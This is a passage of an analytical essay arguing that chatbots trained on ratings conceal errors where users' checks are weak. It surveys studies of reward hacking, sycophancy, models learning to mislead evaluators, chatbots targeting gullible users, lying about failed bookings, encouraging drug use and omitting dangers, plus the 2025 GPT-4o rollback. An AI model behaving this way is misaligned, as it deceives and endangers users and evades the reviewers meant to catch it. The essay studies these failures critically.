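3. Users check outputs in much the same way as the judges did, and miss much the same faults.
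4. The faults that remain after training therefore gather where users' checks are weak.
5. So a user's check catches a smaller share of the faults than the same check would catch in a passive tool, and missing a fault is weaker grounds for blaming the user.

The hidden faults can survive training without anyone wanting them. Birds that eat every insect they notice leave behind the insects that look like twigs, though neither the birds nor the insects planned this. In the same way, training will still keep the errors that judges overlook, even if the developer sincerely wants honest answers and the chatbot has no wishes at all.

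Shapira and colleagues prove a result that supports premise 2. Optimizing for a score makes any trait of an answer, such as flattery or a confident tone, more common if answers with the trait tend to score higher than answers without it. Very high scores count extra in this comparison. A similar result holds if the developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The proof covers traits that nobody has thought to look for. But selection can only spread traits the model already shows, so a model that never flatters anyone will not start because flattery would score well.

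Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of these prompts, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Keeping the top-scoring answer made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, which were the majority.

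Premise 3 is easier to doubt, because judges may be better than users at checking answers. Suppose doctors rate a chatbot's medical answers. The remaining errors will mostly be ones that doctors miss, and patients will miss nearly all of those too. The neutral tool argument relies on the user's check, but a patient's check adds almost nothing here, even if the answers are excellent.

Judges and users can also be the same people. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer answers that match it. If they are right, premise 3 is most secure where companies train on the ratings of their own users.

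### A worked example

A small calculation shows when this kind of selection helps people and when it hurts them. Suppose a system writes 100 answers to a question. Each answer has a quality, q, which is how well it serves the user, and an unearned appeal, a, which is how much more or less judges like it than it deserves. A confident tone might raise a, and clumsy wording might lower it. Both q and a follow bell curves centered on zero. The standard deviation of q is 1, so about two-thirds of the answers are within one point of average quality. The judges can't see q and a separately, so they score each answer as q + a, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer.

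When appeal is mild, it has a spread of 1 and is unrelated to quality. Variance is spread squared, and the variances of unrelated quantities add, so the score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a spread of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 spreads above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 2.51 × √2, or 3.55.

The remaining step is to work out how much of that score is quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for this share:

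share = (variance of q + covariance) / (variance of q + variance of a + 2 × covariance)

The covariance is the correlation between q and a multiplied by their two spreads. It is zero here, so the share is 1/2, and the winner has about 1.77 points each of quality and unearned appeal.

If the appeal is stronger, with a spread of 2, but still unrelated to quality, the score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a spread of about 2.24, and the winner scores about 5.61. One-fifth of that is quality, so q is about 1.12 and a is about 4.49. The developer sees a much higher score than with mild appeal but gets a worse answer.

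Finally, suppose that strong appeal and quality have a correlation of −0.75. This could happen if the most useful answers tell people that they are mistaken, which people dislike. The covariance is −0.75 × 1 × 2 = −1.5, so the variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and the winner again scores about 3.55. The share of quality is (1 − 1.5) / 2 = −1/4, so q is about −0.89. The winning answer is therefore worse than one picked at random, although its score is far above the average of zero.

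| Unearned appeal | Winner's score | Quality (q) | Unearned appeal (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, unrelated to quality | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Strong, unrelated to quality | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| Strong, opposed to quality | 3.55 | −0.89 | 4.43 |

Mild appeal and opposed appeal produce the same winning score, but one winner is well above average quality and the other is well below it. A developer who looked only at the scores could not tell which winner they had.

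These results give the degree view considerable support. When appeal is unrelated to quality, selection improves the answers, even if appeal varies twice as much as quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi's condition for a good outcome is that quality varies more than the error in measuring it. If that holds, no correlation between appeal and quality can make selection harmful. Quality falls only if appeal varies more than quality and has a strong enough negative correlation with it. When appeal varies twice as much as quality, the correlation has to be below −0.5.

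But taking an answer at face value is a mistake in all three cases. Among answers that nobody has selected, unearned appeal averages zero, so a user who trusts appearances is right on average. After selection, answers look between 1.77 and 4.49 points better than they are. This kind of mistake is not unique to AI, since a shopper who picks the best-looking of 100 melons makes it too. But the shopper saw the other 99 melons and can allow for the selection, while a chatbot's user usually sees one answer and doesn't know what the alternatives were.

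It would help to know which case real chatbots resemble, but Majka and El-Mhamdi note that in real settings people can't directly observe the goal or the error. They suggest combining several measures of the same goal, in the hope that the measures' errors partly cancel.

### When a few errors are enormous

Bell curves rarely produce extreme values: an error five standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. Other quantities, such as financial returns, produce extreme values much more often, and statisticians call their distributions heavy-tailed. If judges' errors are heavy-tailed, picking the answer with the highest score can fail even when the errors are unrelated to quality, because that score probably comes from one very large error.

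*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether the usual penalty for straying from the starting model protects RLHF against such errors. If a reward model mistakenly gives 10,000 points to some odd piece of text, a chatbot that writes this text once in 1,000 answers can raise its average score by 10 points while leaving the other 999 answers unchanged. The penalty is small because the chatbot's behavior has hardly changed. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some models can get an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the penalty instead lets quality keep rising.

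*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how strict selection can safely be when errors have very heavy tails. If scores and quality have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, keeping less than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. Keeping only the top 1 percent, as the developer does in the worked example, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

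Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of pieces of text and searching for text that would score unusually well. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found nothing with an enormous score. The models were fairly small, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, but the results suggest that gigantic errors are not the usual problem.

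The same result, however, implies that light-tailed errors unrelated to quality would not cause the eventual decline in quality that Gao and colleagues had earlier measured under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the errors probably do depend on quality, as in the case of opposed appeal, though they allow for other explanations, such as heavier tails in the reward models that Gao's team used.

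Judges' errors can do damage even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, judges score very good and very bad answers correctly but make large mistakes in both directions about middling ones. Selecting only the highest-scoring answers then keeps yielding middling ones, because those are the only answers judges can badly overrate.

### When the system changes its judges

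Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that optimization favors what people can measure over what they want. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behavior and search it for something that will win his vote. Trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he has reached the right conclusion. Christiano draws the same contrast between making someone feel less uncertain and increasing what they know.

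Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies aimed at whatever is easy to measure. He thinks people will notice the problems and improve their measures for a while, but as the systems grow more complex, the fixes will also depend on trial and error and on further proxies. This forecast is about whole societies, and in the discussion below the essay, Christiano wrote that people would still most likely avoid catastrophe. For the argument about users, the forecast matters less than the distinction between persuading Bob and helping him.

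In the worked example, the judges stay the same while the developer searches for answers that suit them. A system might also raise its score by changing the judges. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss "feedback tampering," in which a system influences the feedback that trains its reward function. A system has what they call an instrumental goal to influence feedback if it can do so and if doing so increases its reward. It may not need to understand people to do this. Everitt and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the point that "competence often precedes comprehension."

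*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for such incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its possible effects. For a recommender system, one path might run from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to clicks. The system may then have an incentive to change the opinions. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, posts that stir up emotion will lead to more clicks later. The diagram rules the incentive out if it has no such path, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing *can* affect another.

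The 2021 paper also proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the system's reward, as long as the model predicts what the user would click on with their original opinions, unaffected by the posts they have seen since. *Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that the incentive to change those opinions may return, depending on how developers obtained their model of the user.

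Even a successful remedy may not protect users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a simulation in which a related method removed a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences. Those preferences changed less than before but still drifted, because repeated exposure to a topic shifted them and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics.

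This possibility weakens premise 1 further. *REALab* (2020) gives the example of an automated assistant whose user comes to approve of actions they would not have endorsed at the start. The user's check then fails for a different reason, because their standards have changed.

Not every trained system has this opportunity. According to *Machine learning, functions and goals*, reinforcement learning can produce systems that exploit how their outputs affect what they encounter next, whereas supervised learning, which trains on examples with known answers, does not. Changing users also does little to raise the score of a chatbot trained one answer at a time against a fixed reward model, because the score doesn't depend on what the user thinks afterward. The risk is greater when developers reward results over a long conversation or many visits.

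### Intended function and selected function

Whether a chatbot that flatters its user has malfunctioned depends on where its function comes from. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists several possible answers, and a simple one is that a system's function comes from its designers' intentions. On this view, if the designers wanted an honest assistant, the flattering chatbot is defective in the same way as a watch that runs slow.

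Another answer, much like Heyndels's account of the totem pole, comes from biology. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because that is why natural selection preserved hearts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this idea to language models, whose internal settings have the functions that training selected them to perform. If judges' liking for flattery helped shape a chatbot, then training selected partly for flattery, and the chatbot is working normally when it flatters.

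Functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) uses the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and is now known as a toy. Likewise, a language model that starts out predicting the next word may acquire the function of satisfying users or sounding agreeable.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of the same change. Training a model only to predict text doesn't select against falsehood as such, because the training signal doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. Human raters care about truth, so RLHF can give a model the task of producing truthful answers. This seems right, but it also implies that RLHF doesn't select against falsehoods that raters fail to notice.

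It can be difficult to say what a system was selected for, because a history of selection often fits more than one description. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether part of a toad's visual system has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things, since either would have helped the toad's ancestors catch food. Similarly, training may have selected a chatbot for giving true answers or for giving answers that strike raters as true. The argument about users doesn't depend on settling this, because the chatbot's errors will be concentrated in the same areas under either description.

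Both the intended and the selected function can matter to responsibility. The intended function is what the company meant to offer, and may be what it advertises. When the two differ, the selected function better predicts what the product will do, but a user has no easy way to discover it.

### Do markets select in the same way?

The most serious objection is that markets also select products by people's judgment, as they did with slot machines and some advertisements. If the argument puts chatbots in a different category from hammers, it must put slot machines there too. It might even put hammers in that category, since their makers also pay attention to what sells.

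Christiano acknowledges much of this. In his essay, he describes machine learning as strengthening forces that already favor easily measured goals, and says its effects may for some time look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest. In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson says he doesn't expect such systems to be much more powerful, or less aligned with human goals, than modern capitalism.

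The best response is to concede the point about slot machines. The definition of a difference in kind concerns an inference and does not mention AI, so some older products belong in the same category as chatbots. Conceding this means giving up the claim that trained systems are unprecedented, but it does not support the neutral tool argument, which is just as weak for any older product whose makers selected it to look better than it is.

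A hammer differs from a chatbot trained on ratings because its sales depend on more than buyers' first impressions. If the head flies off, the maker will lose customers, however good the hammer looked in the shop. A rating given a minute after reading an answer reflects only how the answer looked at the time. Chatbot companies can also lose customers by misleading them, but only if the customers find out. A person who follows bad career advice may never trace the disappointment back to a chatbot.

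Training may select much harder than any market does, as defenders of the difference in kind sometimes add, but that is a difference of degree. Whether harder selection helps or harms depends on how good the signal is. In the worked example, keeping the best of 10,000 answers instead of the best of 100 raises quality from 1.77 to 2.72 when appeal is mild, but lowers it from −0.89 to −1.36 when strong appeal is opposed to quality.

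The market comparison also suggests that the important distinction may be between abilities within a single product, depending on whether they were trained on automatic tests or human ratings. If developers trained a chatbot to write programs that pass automatic tests, its remaining errors will mostly be ones the tests miss. A programmer who reads the code carefully could still catch many of them, because people may not miss the same errors as the tests. The same chatbot may have learned to comment on novels from the ratings of writers who enjoyed hearing that their own were good. A novelist who rereads those comments just as carefully is repeating a check that the comments have already passed.

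## Do systems trained on ratings learn to mislead the people who rate them?

If training on ratings favors the errors that raters overlook, as the argument for a difference in kind implies, people should accept a larger share of a system's wrong outputs after training than before it. Researchers can test this by measuring the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct.

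Higher approval would be weak evidence by itself that a system had learned to mislead its raters, because approval also rises when the answers improve. To test for this, researchers need outputs whose correctness they can establish independently, and evaluators who must judge those outputs without knowing which are correct.

### A robot hand and 266 misconceptions

In the best-known early example, from 2017, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The example comes from work by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who trained systems on people's choices between pairs of short clips, so that nobody had to write the goal as a formula (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also describes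 a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour.

The raters were watching a flat image and could not judge depth, so they missed the fault. The researchers noticed it and added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate. This is a single anecdote, and a fairly reassuring one, since everyone involved knew what a real grasp looks like and could check again.

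With chatbots, the weakness is harder to see. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

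The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and showed crowdworkers two replies, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed convincingly. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. For the misconceptions that were hardest to recognize, the reward model for Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time.

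The agreeing replies came from a model told to agree, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows what can mislead raters, but not what ordinary training produces. When Sharma and colleagues optimized ordinary answers against the Claude 2 reward model, choosing the best of several answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, while some forms increased during reinforcement learning.

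### An experiment with 45 evaluators

Wen and colleagues tried to measure what ordinary training does to people's judgment, using two tasks for which they could establish the right answer. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, about 34 on average.

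For the reading task, the researchers trained a version of Llama 2, a small open model, in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this task. The other was more general and was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit their own prompts and vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This rule agreed with human verdicts nearly as well (a correlation of 0.59) as two people agreed with each other (0.63).

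They then recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had 10 minutes and could run the program on tests of their own. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

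The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, but the evaluators approved of them more often and judged them less well.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
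| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects how convincing the wrong outputs had become, not a change in the questions' difficulty.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as into the original model's. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting. The programming result is statistically the weakest. It comes from only 10 people, and if training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still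 occur almost 5 percent of the time.

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, or included invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments still included invented evidence, but the evidence sounded relevant, and in one case made-up economic statistics completely persuaded an evaluator. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

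The researchers also trained models using correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

The researchers presented this as the result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98 percent of a trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others.

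The code cut each passage, usually a story, to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage.

The setup is like asking students to write about a novel after reading only its opening pages, for a teacher who has never read it. The students can't learn to be accurate and the teacher can't reward accuracy, so the essays can only become more convincing.

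Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with several changes. They used Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts, gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 percent. (A training curve in their appendix starts at 36 percent and ends at 70.)

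They also ran a version that kept the newer model and the reasoning but hid the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall while the score rose. This complicates their claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in their simulations. The reward hacking disappeared while the text was still missing, so the newer model or the reasoning must have made some difference. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, but a score that climbs while accuracy stays near chance would still be reward hacking in the usual sense.

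They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, because it never saw the stories either. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not train a corrected version to find out.

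Wen's team answered that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text of the story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, and that the team's paper never mentions the restrictions.

The reply has some merit, since most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens and the evaluators had 3. But a reward model that never receives the story has no chance of catching a false claim about it, unlike a person who has skimmed the story. Cutting the text given to the chatbot is even harder to defend, since a developer who wanted correct answers would give it the story it was being asked about.

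The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models still stands, but the reading results are now weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models. The programming result is better evidence because its reward never depended on a story. It also closely matches the argument about users. People check programs with a few simple tests, and training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. The resulting programs tended to pass people's tests even when the programs were wrong.

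Accuracy rose in the corrected run, but people could still have caught a smaller share of the wrong answers, so the rise does not refute the argument about users' checks. If accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, as in that run, while the share of wrong answers that people accept rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, as in the original human study, the number of wrong answers accepted would fall only from about 24 to about 20 per 100 answers. These figures come from two different experiments, so this is only an illustration.

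### How much do raters reward agreement?

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks for the same problem by counting four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After RLHF, the share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80 percent, and all four kinds of language became much more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, as we would expect if the argument is right, though the counts do not establish that anyone believed the misleading language.

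Shapira and colleagues also found that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before it. In their mathematics, the size of the increase can vary widely because it depends on how often the starting model already agrees. Suppose raters slightly prefer agreement, choosing an agreeing answer over a correction 55 percent of the time. If the starting model agrees with a false claim half the time, fairly strong optimization (β = 3 in the formula for RLHF) raises this to about 65 percent. If the starting model is confident of the facts and agrees only 1 percent of the time, the same optimization raises this to about 1.8 percent.

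But agreement is often the right response, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tried to separate appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. They had an AI model grade more than 40,000 examples from three collections of human preferences on whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. On a sample of about 400 examples, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts about 92 percent of the time.

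The collections differ in who judged the answers. Chatbot Arena's votes come from people who typed their own prompts. In Anthropic's collection, which Sharma's team studied, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values and uses annotators in five countries. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

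| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement involved claims that deserved it. This is evidence against the simple explanation that raters like flattery and so teach it to chatbots. It also fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that most of the sycophancy in three small models was present before any preference training.

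The figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, and it concerns people who have done something wrong, or misread a relationship, and ask a chatbot about it. It seems to support Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more. However, the overall preference for agreement was slightly weaker in Chatbot Arena than among Anthropic's crowdworkers, and the collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison can't settle whether the conjecture is right.

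Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to favor agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained one small model on each set of instructions and another on instructions favoring the opposite value. By the end of training, models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite values. The gap was small but had grown steadily during training. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap had no consistent direction.

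### When users supply the ratings

Training on ordinary users' reactions raises a different problem, because a chatbot may have information about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. Micah Carroll, who helped lead the work, is also one of the critics of Wen's experiment.

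The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, selected those with the best and worst ratings, and adjusted the chatbot to write more like the best and less like the worst. The next round used the adjusted chatbot.

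They did this in four settings where they expected trouble. In therapy-like conversations, users described a harmful urge and rated encouragement highly. One user, a chef, thought heroin would help him through a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called this a great idea. In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion a question implied, and in one case it praised Stalin's use of violence.

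The other two settings involved things that users could not see or had not yet experienced. When the chatbot tried to make a booking, it got an error that users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of booking. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something dangerous, such as skip a medicine after an organ transplant. The simulation gave users who took the risk a pleasant experience, which could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

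To make the therapy experiment more realistic, Williams and colleagues repeated it with only 2 percent of users willing to reward the chatbot for encouraging drug use. They also gave the chatbot notes on each user's earlier conversations, and it learned to treat these users differently from the rest. In one comparison, a man said he had yelled at a colleague and snapped at his wife. The chatbot gave him sensible advice about his anger when the notes suggested that he was independent, but told him that his family and staff were to blame when the notes suggested that he was gullible.

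A developer could easily miss this kind of targeting. If 2 percent of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. On two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as it had before training.

The safeguards the researchers tried worked in some settings and backfired in others. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, although the chatbot did better on the standard tests. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but discouraged people from booking instead, for example by telling someone that a film festival's subtitles might be tiring.

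### What simulated users can and cannot establish

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful answers. The experiment can therefore show that a chatbot learns to exploit such a weakness through training, but it can't measure how many real people have the weakness or how strongly. The notes may also have made gullible users easier to identify than in real life. In further runs where half the users were open to manipulation, the chatbot could still learn to target them from subtler clues, though in some cases it had slightly more trouble telling them apart from other users.

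Williams and colleagues respond that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which is plausible. They did not train on real people's ratings because it would have been expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. Instead, they cited Wen's experiment as evidence that real people can also be misled, and called it a conservative estimate of what would happen with users. Carroll and two others have since cast doubt on much of that experiment, so it offers less support.

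The real-world evidence is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the few platforms known to optimize for users' reactions. Those platforms may also attract more lonely or distressed people, so the training may not be the cause.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether describing a user to a model makes it more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't. They gave 14 widely used models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, a message designed to invite undeserved agreement, either alone or after a one-paragraph profile of its fictional sender. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little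 difference.

Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent from people who seemed open to it. The study shows that widely used chatbots adjust their agreement to the person they are talking to, but it does not trace this to training on users' ratings.

### Separate answers for raters and users

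Systems trained on ratings can learn to mislead paid raters, but nobody has shown that they usually do. Wen's programming experiment is the best evidence that training can make errors harder to catch. The corrected reading experiment suggests that accuracy can improve a great deal when the reward model has the necessary information. Raters also have some protection against being misled. A chatbot usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so training can favor only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters often have no personal stake in the answer, and a developer can give them more time or better tools.

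Users lack most of this protection. They often judge advice about their own beliefs and plans, they usually rate it before they know how it turned out, and the chatbot may have a record of their earlier conversations. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's experiment, but they accept that optimizing for users' ratings has led to misleading behavior in real products. The best-known case is the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. There is therefore more reason for concern about users than about raters, although the most detailed experiment on users did not involve real people.

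If a system can target some users, asking others about their experience also becomes a less reliable check. If a hammer has served 98 of its 100 owners well, the other two can reasonably expect the same. But 98 users of a chatbot like the one in the therapy experiment could honestly recommend it to the two people it would harm.

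## Can users tell when a chatbot has been tuned to please them?

Laboratory experiments can show how training might teach a chatbot to please people against their interests, but the neutral tool argument is about products that people actually use. It depends on those people noticing when a chatbot agrees with them for bad reasons. The April 2025 ChatGPT update is a useful test because OpenAI collected some users' verdicts before the launch, and the wider public judged the update differently afterward.

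### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better memory, fresher data and the new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

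For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. HH also did well on OpenAI's other tests, but none of the company's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy.

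The only warning came from employees who talked to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks." Accounts of this warning differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and that three employees described a chat channel the team had set up to discuss the model's sycophancy. Either way, the company gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' impressions.

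The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately began complaining about absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential." Late Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

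On May 2, the company said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. In doing so, it conceded that users can like a model that it should not release. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations when it announced an update.

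### The version that OpenAI restored

The restored version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept it anyway, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming. GG had been the default for about a month before HH replaced it, and no public outcry had forced OpenAI to withdraw it.

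Some of the people most affected by ChatGPT's behavior that spring were delighted with it. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who thought the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, but some of the people trusted it completely while it told them things like how to talk to spirits.

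In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By October, Altman had promised a friendlier ChatGPT, and users could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly." The same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

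Users in the A/B test liked the flattering chatbot, but after it reached millions of people in April, the public recognized the problem within days and made the company fix it. A defender of the neutral tool argument can fairly cite the public's response as evidence that users can tell when a chatbot is flattering them. One possible explanation for the difference is that a person in an A/B test reacts to answers about their own plans, and one warm answer seems like good service. After the launch, people could compare their answers in public, and some asked questions designed to expose the flattery. The question about the soggy cereal cafe worked well because the person who asked it, unlike most people with a business plan, already knew the answer.

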